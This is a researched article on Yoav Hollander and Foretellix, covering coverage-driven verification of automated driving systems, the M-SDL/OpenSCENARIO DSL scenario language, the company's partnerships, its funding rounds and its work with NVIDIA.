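# Yoav Hollander and Foretellix: founding, funding, partnerships and safety mission

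## From chip testing to driving: how Hollander started Foretellix

Yoav Hollander is an Israeli software engineer who created e, a programming language for checking chip designs, and later founded Foretellix, where he is chief technology officer. The Tel Aviv company sells software that tests automated driving systems. Its product, Foretify, generates very large numbers of driving situations, runs them on simulators or looks for them in recorded drives, and reports which kinds of situation the tests covered and where the driving system failed. Vehicle makers and their suppliers use it for self-driving cars and for driver-assistance functions, such as automatic emergency braking, that help a human driver who remains responsible. Foretellix now markets its software as a "Physical AI toolchain" that also prepares training data for driving systems.

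Engineers call this work verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification is what people need. In the first post on the Foretellix blog, in July 2015, Hollander used the term more loosely to mean finding faults and unwanted side effects in man-made systems "before they annoy a customer / destroy a project / kill somebody".

### The e language and Verisity

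Hollander studied computer science at Ben-Gurion University and then built test systems at the Israeli design centres of two American companies, the chip maker National Semiconductor and the computer maker DEC. He developed the programming language e in 1992 with help from Amos Noy, Yaron Kashai and Guy Mosenson. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Yoav Hollander*, the name is a joke on C++ and stands for "English minus minus". In 1995 he founded InSpec, soon renamed Verisity, to sell Specman, the tool that runs e programs. Specman reached the market in 1996.

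Chip makers needed it because their chips had outgrown hand-written tests. The industry site SemiWiki dates the crisis to the late 1980s. Designers of small chips had simulated a few made-up input sequences and looked at the resulting waveforms. For larger chips, dedicated verification engineers listed every feature and wrote a test for each one. A test might be a long file of processor instructions, fed to the design one at a time. Efrat Shneydor of Team Specman recalled in *Why Do We Need a Verification Language?* (2016) that some of these files lasted ten years because nobody remembered their purpose or dared to change them.

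With Specman, an engineer wrote a short test containing a few constraints, or rules about which values may occur, and a solver filled in the rest at random. A design change that had once meant editing hundreds of tests might then require adding only one constraint. In this process, called coverage-driven verification, the engineer periodically read a report of which situations the tests had reached and added constraints to steer new tests towards the others.

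In Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?* (2026), Hollander writes that he "co-originated" the method. That description is fair, since by SemiWiki's account verification teams were already using random inputs, self-checking tests and improvised coverage counts before his language, e, existed. Hollander's language combined these techniques in a form that other companies could buy, and it later influenced SystemVerilog, which many chip engineers use for the same work today.

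In 2005, Cadence, a large supplier of chip-design software, bought Verisity for about $315 million in cash. Hollander became chief technology officer of Cadence's new verification division under Moshe Gavrielov, Verisity's former chief executive, who now chairs the board of Foretellix.

### Three founding dates

Foretellix began as an investigation into whether coverage-driven verification could work for "complex socio-technical systems", as Hollander put it in the July 2015 post. He wrote that how to go about it was still open, and offered the motto "even we are not quite sure what we are doing". Cars were one of several candidates. A few weeks before that post, he had gone to a symposium on autonomous vehicle testing in Stuttgart, and the replies to his trip report persuaded him to start the blog. In another early post he considered a single verification framework for everything, but called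 the idea "slightly crazy" and judged it probably impossible for now. By 2017 most of his posts were about vehicles, including how to write driving scenarios, how to test machine-learning components against written rules, and what to make of a formal safety model from the driver-assistance company Mobileye.

The other two founders joined Hollander gradually. Gil Amid, a former Intel vice president, later recalled in JNS's *Israeli high-tech company sets global standard for vehicle safety checks* that he, Hollander and Ziv Binyamini met again in 2016, concluded that chip-testing methods would suit autonomous cars, and decided to act in 2017. He said they all remembered the costly recall of an Intel processor in the 1990s over a flaw in its floating-point arithmetic, and saw carmakers heading for a similar crisis. Hollander thanked both men for comments on a post he published in December 2016,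 which supports Amid's account. On 27 March 2018, Hollander noted that Binyamini had "just joined Foretellix as CEO". Two days later, Ravet (2018) reported in *Foretellix, which Wants to Fix Software Bugs in Autonomous Cars* that the company had raised its first money from private investors and begun recruiting.

Published founding dates differ by three years, apparently because they refer to different events. Ravet gives 2015, when Hollander started his investigation under the Foretellix name. Some sources give 2017, which fits the decision to build a business. *Autonomous vehicle vision edging closer to reality with verification by Israel's Foretellix* (Sinai, 2020) gives early 2018, when the company had seed money and a chief executive. The official job titles reflect this sequence, with Hollander as "Founder" and Binyamini and Amid each as "Co-Founder".

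Binyamini, the chief executive, told CTech in *We have the most critical ingredient to make autonomous systems safe* that he spent ten years in chip verification at Intel before joining Verisity. He later ran the simulation and verification business at Cadence. Amid worked for 30 years at Intel, where his responsibilities included the teams that built its verification tools. In 2019, Automotive Industries' *from quantity of miles to quality of coverage* listed his role at Foretellix as operations and business development. By August 2020 he was responsible for operations and regulatory affairs, and he still is.

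Hollander is responsible for the technology, and his blog is the best evidence of his own contribution. In a Foretellix post of March 2018, written after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, he described the system he thought the industry needed, with a library of adjustable scenarios and a language built on constraints and coverage. The same scenario would run on simulators, test tracks and streets, and the public and regulators could understand the results without a deep technical discussion. He added that Foretellix was working on such a system, but that no single company could do it alone.

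When Foretellix (2019) announced its Foretify technology a little over a year later, the announcement quoted only Binyamini, but the technology's parts were recognisably those in Hollander's post: an open scenario language (M-SDL, which later fed into an industry standard), automatic generation of many variants from one description, and a single coverage report from many test platforms. Hollander is also an inventor on a patent, granted to the company in June 2024, for monitoring whether an autonomous vehicle behaves properly. Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents 2024* lists Oded Doron Hirschfeld and Yaron Kashai as his co-inventors; Kashai had helped him with e three decades earlier. The product was not Hollander's work alone, as Foretellix's *Our team* describes another early employee, Ohad Schwarzberg, as driving the development and architecture of the company's products.

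### How the method works on a road

In a cut-in, for example, another car moves into the lane just ahead of the car under test. An engineer first writes this as a scenario, a description of a driving situation that can run with many different values. The other car may come from either side, at any speed and distance within stated limits. Those limits depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather and other conditions the makers designed the driving system for.

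The software then picks values at random within the limits and runs the result, usually in a simulator. During the run, it applies automatic rules called checkers to the tested car, for instance that the car must not collide or must keep a minimum distance. The software also records which values occurred. Over many runs, these records give the coverage, which is the share of a defined set of situations that testing has reached. Engineers then aim new runs at the situations that testing has missed and repeat the process.

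Choosing test inputs purely at random would waste most of the runs. Hollander explains why with a chip example in Foretellix's *Verification, coverage and maximization* (2016). An arithmetic unit takes two 32-bit numbers and a 2-bit code for the operation, which makes 2⁶⁶ possible inputs, and the engineer can do a million runs. If every number is equally likely, those runs will probably never include zero or the largest possible integer, where an engineer expects mistakes. So the engineer divides the inputs into groups Hollander calls buckets, and gives each bucket where mistakes seem likely its own share of the runs. A "cross" combines the buckets of two or more properties.

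The same bookkeeping applies to the cut-in. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose the engineers distinguish 2 sides, 5 speed bands, 5 gap sizes, 4 kinds of weather and 3 road curvatures. That makes

2 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 600 combinations.

If 1,000 runs reach 420 of the 600 combinations, coverage is 70%, and engineers use the missing 180 to guide the next runs. Covering those 180 would take about 3,500 more runs on average if each run were equally likely to land on any of the 600 combinations, but only 180 runs if the engineers could set every value directly.

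In practice they often cannot, because the engineers choose the other car's speed, but the gap at the moment of the cut-in also depends on what the tested car has just done. In Foretellix's *AV coverage and performance metrics* (2019), Hollander gives an overtaking example with the same difficulty. In 500 of 2,000 runs the overtaking is on the right, and in 90 the speed is between 70 and 80 kilometres an hour, but no run has both, which checking each property separately would not show.

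Testing a combination once is also weak evidence, since a bug may appear only at certain values within it. In practice, engineers therefore grade coverage by comparing the number of hits in each bucket with a target, and they give some buckets more weight than others. If the engineers in the cut-in example wanted five hits in each combination, they would need at least 3,000 runs, and their grade after 1,000 runs would be at most a third of the full grade.

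### Why 70% is not a safety score

Coverage would still be 70% if the tested car had crashed in all 420 of those combinations. Hollander wrote the 2019 post because people in the industry kept confusing whether a scenario happened with whether the car performed well in it. Foretellix's current product documentation also separates the two, with a coverage grade for the first and performance indicators for the second.

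The second question is harder. In another of Hollander's examples, the car came within 0.7 seconds of a collision in 50 of 2,000 runs. That may be good driving in a very demanding scenario, but it is probably a fault in an easy one. Somebody has to write a formula that uses the context to turn the raw measurement into a grade between 0 and 1, and that sets a threshold below which the run counts as an error. Binyamini and Amid rested much of their case for the company on the parallel with chips, which is weakest here. In *Autonomous Vehicles Verification*, a talk to verification engineers, Hollander (2019) said that the pass-fail criteria for vehicles are "much less well-defined" than for electronics.

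Coverage and performance grades also do not give an accident rate. The method deliberately runs rare and difficult situations far more often than a driver would meet them, so the share of runs that fail is not an estimate of the share of journeys that would fail. Hollander considers calculating a single figure for the remaining risk a separate and very hard problem.

### "Quality of coverage" in place of "quantity of miles"

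Foretellix went to market in 2019 with the phrase "measurable safety" and the slogan that the industry should move from "quantity of miles" to "quality of coverage". Binyamini used the slogan in the company's funding announcement in January and again at the launch in May. The company was criticizing the practice of reporting how far test cars had driven and how often a human had to take over.

There is a strong case against using mileage to prove that autonomous vehicles are safe. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death in every 100 million miles, the figure Hollander used in 2018. By the usual statistical rule, a fleet would have to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no worse than human drivers. The software also keeps changing, and *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, a commentary on safety claims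 in the industry, points out that every update, equipment change or new operating area can make past driving less predictive. An article in Automotive Testing Technology International therefore raises the question of how many of the miles were driven with the latest release, and recommends coverage-driven verification to fill the gap in evidence.

Driving test miles still has one advantage over measuring coverage, because a car on a real road meets things that nobody put on a list. The 600 cut-in combinations don't include darkness, a dirty camera or a trailer, so testing all 600 could reveal nothing about how a car handles those conditions. The same limitation applies to one of Binyamini's own examples. Volvo had recalled 750,000 cars because their automatic emergency braking failed at certain temperatures, and Binyamini told Sinai that with Foretellix's system there was "a very high likelihood"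 of finding the fault earlier. That depends on whether somebody had thought to vary the temperature, and on whether the test platform reproduced its effect on the brakes.

Chip engineers have argued over the same weakness. A contributor to Semiconductor Engineering's *The Verification Conundrum* objects that coverage points do not correspond to functions a test has exercised and checked. The contributor thinks the industry made an expensive mistake by accepting them as a good enough proxy.

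Hollander concedes much of this. "We may have forgotten to specify some coverage," he wrote in the 2016 post, and he added that testing by running a system never gives absolute guarantees. Part of his answer is that random variation can produce combinations nobody listed. He argued in 2018 that if the Uber car had misclassified a person in dark clothes walking a bicycle loaded with bags, a good system would have had a fair chance of finding that without anyone thinking of the exact combination. This works when the clothes, the bicycle and the bags are already in the simulator. Random variation cannot add something the simulator lacks, such as the tsunami Hollander likes to mention, in which a car that stops by default does the wrong thing. He calls such gaps in the stated requirements "spec bugs".

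Once somebody notices the gap, the engineers add it to the list and the coverage grade falls. If they split each of the 600 cut-in combinations into day and night versions, and every earlier run was in daylight, coverage drops from 70% to 35% although the car is as safe as before.

Hollander has never promised to test every situation, although Binyamini told Sinai that there are more situations than people can think of, "but you have to test all of them". Hollander wrote in 2016 that verification is never complete, and *Spec bugs* (Hollander, 2025) describes it as an optimisation game in which the aim is to remove as much risk as possible each week with fixed computing power and a fixed number of people. This is a good answer for an engineer choosing what to run over the weekend, because a flawed map of the gaps is still better than none. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether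 a car may go on sale, because it doesn't settle how much testing is enough, a question Hollander expressly left out of the 2016 post.

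## The open scenario language and the deals with vehicle makers and simulation companies

Foretellix gives away the language engineers use to write scenarios and sells Foretify, the software that turns those scenarios into tests. The company published the language, M-SDL (Measurable Scenario Description Language), on 23 September 2019 under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone may use it, change it or build a product on it (Foretellix, 2019).

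Hollander had explained the reasons in December 2018, in Foretellix's *Bridging AV verification and AV regulation*. He wanted carmakers, suppliers and regulators to be able to use the same scenario on different simulators and test tracks, and under different countries' road rules. A private language would have made that hard, because each organisation would have needed Foretellix's product to use a scenario.

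Regulators were an important part of the plan. Hollander guessed that a developer needs about a billion scenario runs to verify an automated vehicle. A regulator might require only 100 scenarios on a track and 10,000 in simulation, but he proposed that it also inspect the coverage from the developer's billion runs. To do that, the regulator and the developer have to define scenarios such as a cut-in the same way.

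Carmakers had also spent heavily on simulators and scenario libraries and would not throw them away. In Foretellix's *Misc. stuff* (2019), Hollander described scenario software that sits above a customer's existing simulators and connects to them through adapters. Foretellix therefore did not have to sell its own simulator, and companies that sold simulators could become partners. A drawback of an open language is that rivals may build tools for it too.

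### A cut-in written in M-SDL

Foretellix's *Measurable Scenario Description Language Reference* (2020) includes a complete cut-in scenario of about 20 lines. It needs a road with at least two lanes and has two phases. In the first, which lasts between 1 and 5 seconds, the tested car drives at 30 to 70 kilometres an hour. The other car starts 5 to 100 metres behind it and finishes 5 to 15 metres ahead. In the second phase, which lasts 2 to 5 seconds, the other car changes lane. Two lines describe that movement. The first puts the other car in the next lane, on whichever side the tool has picked, and the second puts it in the tested car's lane by the end of the phase. The second line reads:

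```
lane(same_as: dut.car, at: end)
```

Here `dut.car` is the car being tested. "Dut" stands for "device under test", a chip engineering term. Neither line contains a steering angle or a path. Engineers call such a language declarative because it describes what should happen, and the tool computes how to make it happen.

The tool has to pick values that are possible together. A car that starts 100 metres behind has to gain at least 105 metres in at most 5 seconds, which means driving about 76 kilometres an hour faster than the tested car. If the simulated car cannot go that fast, the tool has to choose a shorter starting distance.

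A separate short file names the map and the simulator, so an engineer can move the test to another simulator by changing only that file. The engineer can also add a line that fixes the lane change at 4 seconds, or combine the cut-in with a second scenario at a yield sign and any weather except clear.

Engineers also write down which values the tool should record for coverage. In an example in the trade magazine Mobility Engineering, the tested car's speed during the lane change had never been between 10 and 20 kilometres an hour, or above 110.

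The tested car makes its own decisions, so if it slows down while the other car is drawing level, the planned cut-in may turn into something else. Hollander's solution was to give each scenario two readings. In the active reading, the tool tries to make the scenario happen. In the passive reading, it checks whether the scenario happened in a run, and with which values. He accepted that the active reading would produce somewhat different runs on different simulators, but insisted that the passive reading must give the same answer everywhere. The passive reading also works on recordings of real drives, where nobody planned the cut-in.

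"One scenario, any simulator" therefore refers to the scenario's definition, which may play out differently in each simulator. At the workshop that prompted Hollander's 2018 post, participants thought portability was very desirable but hard to achieve, and he described the idea of a reference implementation as a "hot potato" that nobody wanted to own. ASAM (2022), the standards body that later adopted much of the language, does not guarantee that two tools will reproduce a scenario exactly, and warns that exact reproduction becomes less assured as descriptions become more abstract. A regulator who uses one definition to compare two cars gives both the same kind of test, but rarely an identical one.

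Hollander thought the hardest compromise was between power and readability, since some of the intended readers do not program. In Foretellix's *M-SDL, the autonomous vehicles verification language, is now open* (2019), he judged that M-SDL had struck a good balance and invited readers to disagree. A non-programmer can probably follow the line of code above, but the manual, which describes the language as "small", is more than 170 pages long.

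### From M-SDL to OpenSCENARIO DSL

The simulation company Vires had already created a format called OpenSCENARIO, which described exact scenarios in XML, a machine-readable text format, and had donated it to ASAM. On 13 November 2018 (Fraunhofer ITWM, *Kick-off Workshop ASAM OpenSCENARIO*, 2018), ASAM held a workshop on the format's future. About 130 people took part in person or online.

Hollander gave a talk there on the need for a concise, composable, measurable and portable language. Speakers from Daimler and BMW also asked for a high-level language. Hollander was "cautiously optimistic" afterwards and wrote that Foretellix would attend the next workshop, in Munich in January, and was determined to open its language.

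Amid led the work inside ASAM, the standards body. He organised an informal discussion group in which carmakers, regulators and newcomers presented their requirements. When ASAM began a formal "concept project" in spring 2019, he was elected to lead it. Hollander went to the first meeting with him and presented the adapter design. The participants could not agree on what a "test" and a "run" were, though Hollander had suggested that they surely could.

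Foretellix (2020) announced in April that ASAM's concept document for OpenSCENARIO 2.0 used M-SDL for all its examples of the new kind of language. The document also adopted the idea of two readings. ASAM then started a development project, for which it lists about 40 participants, including BMW, Toyota, Honda, Bosch, Huawei and Applied Intuition, which also sells simulation software for automated driving. ASAM issued a public draft in December 2021 and took comments until the end of March 2022. The final standard (ASAM, 2022) is dated 20 July 2022, although ASAM's project page gives 20 June.

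Amid told JNS that the December draft was "almost the final version of our language". ASAM's *Introduction* (2026) describes the current version, which is still declarative, uses constraints, and lets engineers adapt a scenario for one test without changing the original. The M-SDL manual lists the same features, sometimes in nearly the same words. Both documents also state that collecting values from successful runs measures a vehicle's safety. That claim is too strong, because coverage does not measure safety.

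The phrase "our language" leaves out much of other people's work. The new standard kept the event-based way of running scenarios from OpenSCENARIO 1.0. The project group also set out to define road users and their actions in more detail than the old format had, and wrote guidance for converting old scenarios. In 2020 Klaus Estenfeld, ASAM's managing director, thanked Foretellix together with "all other project members", and expected many more companies to contribute. Hollander had thanked members of the ASAM project in 2019 for helping to shape M-SDL itself. ASAM credits the participating organisations as a group, so M-SDL seems best described as the foundation on which a much larger group built the standard.

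In 2022, ASAM planned to replace the old format by the end of 2024 by merging it into the new language, which would not support XML. Instead, as ASAM's *Backward compatibility* explains, it split them into two standards with separate version numbers, OpenSCENARIO XML and OpenSCENARIO DSL. ASAM released version 2.1.0 of the DSL on 7 March 2024 and version 2.2.0 on 19 March 2026.

ASAM (2026) recommends XML for precise, predictable scenarios and the DSL for large-scale verification and validation. It no longer requires the two to stay aligned. Amid's boast to JNS that an Israeli company had turned its language "into a global standard" therefore refers to one of two current standards for describing scenarios.

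Adoption of the language is hard to judge. More than 500 engineers from 250 organisations had downloaded M-SDL by April 2020, but downloads are evidence of interest more than use. ASAM credits 26 organisations as authors of the DSL, including Foretellix, BMW, Bosch and Siemens, as well as several Foretellix partners, among them DENSO, dSPACE, MathWorks and Torc. Contributing engineers' time is a better sign of commitment than downloading the language, but it does not show how many of these organisations use it to test vehicles every day.

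### Connections to simulators

Foretellix needed simulators for its adapters to connect to. On 23 May 2019, CTech reported that it had partnered with the simulation company Metamoto, which four months later joined Foretellix's programme for collecting comments on M-SDL. The German company dSPACE became a partner in December 2021. More recent partners supply narrower parts of the process, as MathWorks (2025) and Foretellix's *Joint solution enables end-to-end data curation, audit, reconstruction, and scenario variation* (2025) describe.

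| Partner | Announced | What the partner supplies | What Foretellix supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamoto | May 2019 | Simulation | Scenario-based verification |
| dSPACE | December 2021 | Simulation | Foretify, connected to dSPACE's simulation |
| MathWorks | February 2025 | Simulink and Automated Driving Toolbox, in which the scenarios run | Scenario generation, coverage and performance measures |
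| Parallel Domain | November 2025 | Artificial camera, radar and lidar data in scenes rebuilt from recorded drives | Scenario generation, large-scale runs and coverage analysis |
| Inverted AI | November 2025 | Models of human behaviour that control the other road users | The situation to test, the test conditions and the analysis |
| Voxel51 | December 2025 | Checks for misaligned sensors and poor labels in recorded data | A search for gaps in the recordings, and new variations to fill them |

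All six are arrangements between suppliers to make their products work together. A carmaker may or may not then buy the combination. Only the MathWorks announcement came with a named user, Mazda.

The Voxel51 arrangement uses the passive reading. Foretify first searches a developer's recorded drives to find which situations they contain and which are missing, and picks the most useful clips. Voxel51's software checks the data in those clips, because a badly calibrated camera can spoil a three-dimensional reconstruction and waste weeks of work. Once other software has rebuilt the scenes, Foretify varies what happens in them and measures coverage again.

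Inverted AI trained its models on large amounts of real driving, so the simulated drivers react to the tested car in a lifelike way. This realism makes them harder to control, which is a problem when an engineer needs a particular driver to do a particular thing, such as cut in. Hollander anticipated this in 2018, when he wrote that nobody can simply order such a driver to turn left now, and that the best available command is to try to turn left as soon as possible. The more freedom the simulated drivers have, the more engineers depend on the passive reading to find out which scenario they got. When the companies announced the integration on 13 November 2025, it was available only to selected partners.

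### Mobileye and the formula for safe driving

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance systems that Intel then owned, had a different approach to safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a mathematical model, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), of the minimum requirements that every self-driving car should satisfy. One rule calculates a safe following distance from the speeds of both cars, a reaction time, and assumptions about how hard each car can brake. Intel promoted RSS as a way to prove that a car would not cause accidents for which it could be blamed.

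Hollander responded in Foretellix's *On Mobileye's formal model of AV safety*. He thought Mobileye's paper had "several issues" but was an important start. His reservations fit his general view that formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check a system, would have only a limited role for autonomous and machine-learning systems because they are so complex. By December 2018 he thought regulation might include formal components such as RSS, alongside standards for the development process and evidence from testing.

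On 19 October 2020, CTech reported a joint demonstration by the two companies concerning a new United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane while the human stays ready to take over. Foretellix supplied a package of scenarios and automatic tests for the regulation. The system under test included a controller based on Mobileye's RSS model.

The demonstration is consistent with Hollander's earlier opinion that the formula was useful but did not prove the whole car safe, since Foretellix still used many scenarios to test a controller that followed the formula. RSS also specifies a minimum distance that a checker can apply, which Foretellix's method needs. Whether that distance is right depends on the assumed braking and reaction time. The demonstration was a single joint exercise on one regulation, and it gives no reason to think that Mobileye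 bought Foretify or that Hollander had dropped his objections.

### Vehicle makers and suppliers

On 17 November 2020, CTech reported that DENSO, the Japanese car-parts maker, would develop its products using Foretify and a new Foretellix package for driver assistance and highway driving. Just over a year later, Foretellix told JNS that its customers included 12 of the world's largest vehicle makers and suppliers. JNS named three of them: DENSO, Volvo Group and the French supplier Valeo.

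Volvo Group, which makes trucks, buses and construction equipment, joined the M-SDL partner programme in 2019. Its partnership with Foretellix, which CTech reported on 2 March 2021, covered large-scale verification of self-driving vehicles on highways and in confined areas. Volvo Group is a separate company from Volvo Cars, which recalled the 750,000 cars with faulty emergency braking. Binyamini said in 2020 that Foretellix's system would very likely have caught that fault, but this is an untested vendor claim about another company's product, and the later deal with Volvo Group doesn't support it. Foretellix listed "Volvo" as a customer in May 2025 without specifying which company, while ASAM credits both Volvo Cars and Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a Volvo Group business, with writing the DSL.

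Among Foretellix's later customers, Torc Robotics, Daimler's self-driving truck company, has the longest public record. In January 2023, CTech reported that Torc planned to use Foretellix's software. In May 2025, Torc's chief executive, Peter Vaughan Schmidt, said the software enabled the large-scale simulation and scenario testing essential to validating Torc's driving system. At the time, Torc aimed to have autonomous trucks on the market by 2027.

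The Chinese carmaker Geely announced in May 2024 that it would connect Foretify to its own simulator and replay variations of its test drives. A year later, Foretellix named Torc, Volvo, Mazda, Woven by Toyota (Toyota's software company) and the self-driving company Nuro as customers. Geely was not on the list, but the list may not have been complete.

Mazda's case is better documented. According to the MathWorks announcement of February 2025, Mazda was already using the combined software to turn recorded drives into simulated scenarios and look for gaps in coverage. Yasuhide Yano, a manager in Mazda's control-systems development, said the tools made efficient and exhaustive verification possible. A method that samples from an enormous number of situations cannot literally be exhaustive, but his statement does confirm that Mazda was working with the software.

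Nuro confirmed most plainly that it used Foretellix. "We use Foretellix as part of our validation stack," said Tilo Schwarz, its vice president of engineering, in the May 2025 announcement. He said Nuro used it to generate scenarios for city streets and highways and to analyse recorded drives. The words "part of" suggest that Nuro also relied on other tools. In the same announcement, Foretellix promised developers that it would halve development time and save them hundreds of millions of dollars. Neither Schwarz nor Schmidt gave a figure for time, money or faults found.

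## Funding rounds and the collaboration with NVIDIA

Foretellix says it has raised $135 million, partly from companies that also use its software or supply parts of it. The best known is the chip maker NVIDIA, which invested in 2023. NVIDIA's software now produces artificial sensor data for Foretellix's tests, and in October 2025 Foretellix announced that it would connect its tools to NVIDIA's driving system.

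### The funding rounds

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead | Other notable investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | March 2018 | $1.5 million or $2 million | None named | Private investors |
| Series A | January 2019 | $14 million | 83North, Jump Capital, NextGear Ventures | OurCrowd |
| Series B | September 2021 | $32 million | MoreTech Ventures | Volvo Group Venture Capital, Nationwide, NI |
| Series C, first closing | May 2023 | $43 million | 83North | Woven Capital (Toyota), NVIDIA, Artofin |
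| Series C, second closing | December 2023 | $42 million | 83North | Temasek, Isuzu |

Ravet, who interviewed Hollander, reported a seed round of $1.5 million, while Sinai later reported $2 million. Globes' *Autonomous vehicle verification co Foretellix raises $1.5m* listed investors and advisers together, including Zohar Zisapel, founder of the RAD Group, and Moshe Gavrielov, Hollander's former chief executive at Verisity.

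The rounds in the table add up to $132.5 million using the lower seed figure. Sinai also put the Series A at $15 million, which would bring the sum to $134 million. Foretellix (2023) gave a total of $135 million when it closed the Series C.

The difference arose before the Series C. Foretellix (2021) gave its total after the Series B as "over $50 million", and $50 million plus the $85 million Series C makes $135 million. The three earlier rounds total only $47.5 million, or $49 million with Sinai's figures. Part of the gap already existed in January 2019, when Pick (2019) reported in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Startup Foretellix Raises $14 Million* that the company had raised $17 million. Small investments that Foretellix did not announce separately, and some rounding, would explain the gap.

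Binyamini said in CTech's *Foretellix adds $42 million to Series C* that the company had aimed to raise $60 million. It raised more than that, but the new investors paid the same price as those in May, so the valuation did not rise.

### Investors with a reason to use the product

Volvo Group was working with Foretellix six months before Volvo's venture fund invested in the company. Toyota's growth fund, Woven Capital, invested in May 2023, and two years later Foretellix listed the fund's sister business, Woven by Toyota, as a customer. Hiroshi Sato, a vice president of Isuzu's engineering division, cited Foretellix's scenario generation and its leading position in the OpenSCENARIO standard as Isuzu's reasons for choosing the company.

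NVIDIA had a different interest, since it earns more when vehicle developers run more simulations on its chips and software. When Foretellix (2023) announced the investment, it already listed at least six simulation companies as partners, including NVIDIA.

Binyamini told CTech in December 2023 that the strategic investors "will be, or are now, our clients". Companies with their own vehicle engineers can judge testing software well, so their investment is a good sign that specialists thought it useful. It is weaker evidence of demand across the industry, because a shareholder gains when Foretellix does well and may prefer it to a rival. The phrase "will be" also includes investors that had not yet bought anything. Isuzu, for example, was not among the customers Foretellix named in May 2025.

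Customers Mazda, Nuro and Torc are stronger evidence of demand because none of them is an announced investor. The funding announcements did not include revenue, which would have measured demand most directly.

### Why artificial sensor data is hard to make

In January 2017, more than a year before the company announced any funding, Hollander described a serious obstacle to his method. A scenario tool calculates the position of every car and pedestrian at each moment, but a self-driving car receives camera images, radar echoes and scans from lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These inputs must all agree with one another. In Foretellix's *The “Synthetic Sensor Input” problem in AV verification* (2017), Hollander wrote that nobody knew how to turn positions into good sensor data. He also wrote that he was no expert on the problem and wished it would go away.

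He found a drawback in every workaround. Engineers could bypass the sensors and give the driving software a list of objects with some random error added. That tests how the car plans its movements, but it leaves out the software that recognises objects, which is often what engineers worry about most. Engineers could also replay a recorded drive, but the recording no longer fits if the tested car moves differently, such as by turning right where the recorded car turned left.

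Video-game engines produced convincing images but did not support lidar or radar, and image-generating neural networks in 2017 mostly produced single frames. Three-dimensional models built from recordings looked more promising. Hollander hoped they would be good enough for testing a whole car in difficult situations, though not for testing the sensors themselves.

In *Time to look at Automated Virtual Testing for AV verification*, Foretellix continued to recommend bypassing the sensors when engineers distrusted a simulator's sensor data. This is harder with many newer "end-to-end" driving systems, in which a neural network turns sensor data into driving actions, because there may be no intermediate point at which to insert a list of objects. Foretellix's *Why High-Fidelity Sensor Simulation Is Critical for AV Development and Testing* argues that developers cannot train or validate such systems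 one component at a time. Foretellix therefore needed realistic sensor data and turned to NVIDIA for much of it.

### From Omniverse to Alpamayo

Foretellix first connected Foretify to Omniverse, NVIDIA's software for building and rendering simulated worlds. It demonstrated the combination at NVIDIA's GTC conference, apparently in March 2024. Foretify directs the other road users, a simulator calculates how everything moves, and Omniverse turns the scene into sensor data. The driving system responds by steering or braking, the simulator updates the car's movement, and the cycle repeats.

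Engineers call this closed-loop simulation. It avoids Hollander's problem with recordings, because Omniverse can render the street on the right if the tested car turns that way.

In January 2025, NVIDIA introduced Cosmos, a set of AI models that generate or alter video, and named Foretellix among the companies that would use it. Two months later, Foretellix announced that it was adopting one of the models, Cosmos Transfer, which can change the weather or lighting in a scene. Katie Washabaugh, who works in product marketing at NVIDIA, and Ohad Schwarzberg, Foretellix's vice president for product and AI, write in *Foretellix Expands Data Automation Toolchain for AI-Powered AV Development* that Cosmos Transfer can turn one scenario into hundreds of variations, including some with graffiti or a dirty lens.

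Foretellix then announced an integration with DRIVE AV, NVIDIA's own driving software, on 28 October 2025. The headline put the integration in the future ("Foretellix to Integrate"), although the text described it as a milestone. The announcement included statements from Binyamini and from Xinzhou Wu, the head of NVIDIA's automotive business, but no test results (Foretellix, 2025). It is good evidence that the two companies were working together on DRIVE AV, but it does not establish that NVIDIA uses Foretify to decide whether the software is ready for the road.

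NVIDIA announced Alpamayo, a family of open AI models and tools for automated driving, at the CES trade show in January 2026. On 1 June, Foretellix (2026) presented a "reference solution" for Alpamayo that combines software with guidance for developers. The process starts by removing errors from recorded drives and labelling what happens in them. Engineers then look for missing situations and use NuRec, NVIDIA's software for rebuilding recorded scenes in three dimensions, to add road users or change their behaviour. Cosmos can vary how the edited scenes look. Foretellix did not name a carmaker using the solution.

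Foretellix has no exclusive right to these tools. MathWorks' *From HD Maps to Photorealistic Driving Video* (2026) describes a similar demonstration, in which Cosmos produced versions of the same simulated scenarios with sun glare, darkness and snow.

### One scenario, from gap to training data

Foretellix's *Creating “Right-of-Way Violator” Scenarios for Synthetic Sensor Data Generation* follows one example through much of this process. During validation, an unnamed driving system struggled at junctions where another driver failed to give way. The recorded drives contained too few such events to train it, especially events where the car responded correctly.

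The engineers described the situation in plain English and then wrote it in OpenSCENARIO DSL, starting from ready-made junction scenarios. A constraint might require the offending car to enter the junction half a second before the other.

In this exercise, a simulated driver replaced the driving system and responded as a good driver should, such as by slowing down or yielding. The simulated drivers of the offending cars ignored stop and yield signs. CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, simulated the physics.

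Foretify generated more than 6,000 valid variants with different junctions, traffic and timing. The engineers examined measures such as the offending car's speed and the good driver's reaction time, and kept a varied selection of runs. Cosmos Transfer then turned these into realistic video and added conditions such as fog, glare and darkness. The videos were for imitation learning, in which a driving system learns to copy the driving in its examples. The system could therefore also learn any mistakes the simulated good driver made.

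Cosmos altered runs that had already finished, so these videos could be used to train a driving system but would not change with its decisions. A closed-loop test would have to render new sensor data as the car moved.

Foretellix did not report whether the driving system handled these junctions better after training. To find out, engineers could run the old and new versions through the same tests and compare the results, which Foretellix lists as a function of *Foretify Evaluate*. The tests would need to include junctions and weather absent from the training data, and preferably real recordings.

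Otherwise the system might pass by learning the peculiarities of the generated video. In 2017, Hollander warned that if developers used artificial images only for dangerous situations, and the sky in those images was too evenly blue, the system could learn to be extra careful only under that kind of sky. He also warned that too many dangerous examples might distort what it learned about ordinary driving.

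### How realistic the generated data is

Some of the limits Hollander described have since eased. MathWorks' demonstration produced video for six cameras around the car, whereas the image generators of 2017 had mostly made single frames. NuRec lets engineers send the tested car along a different path through a recorded scene.

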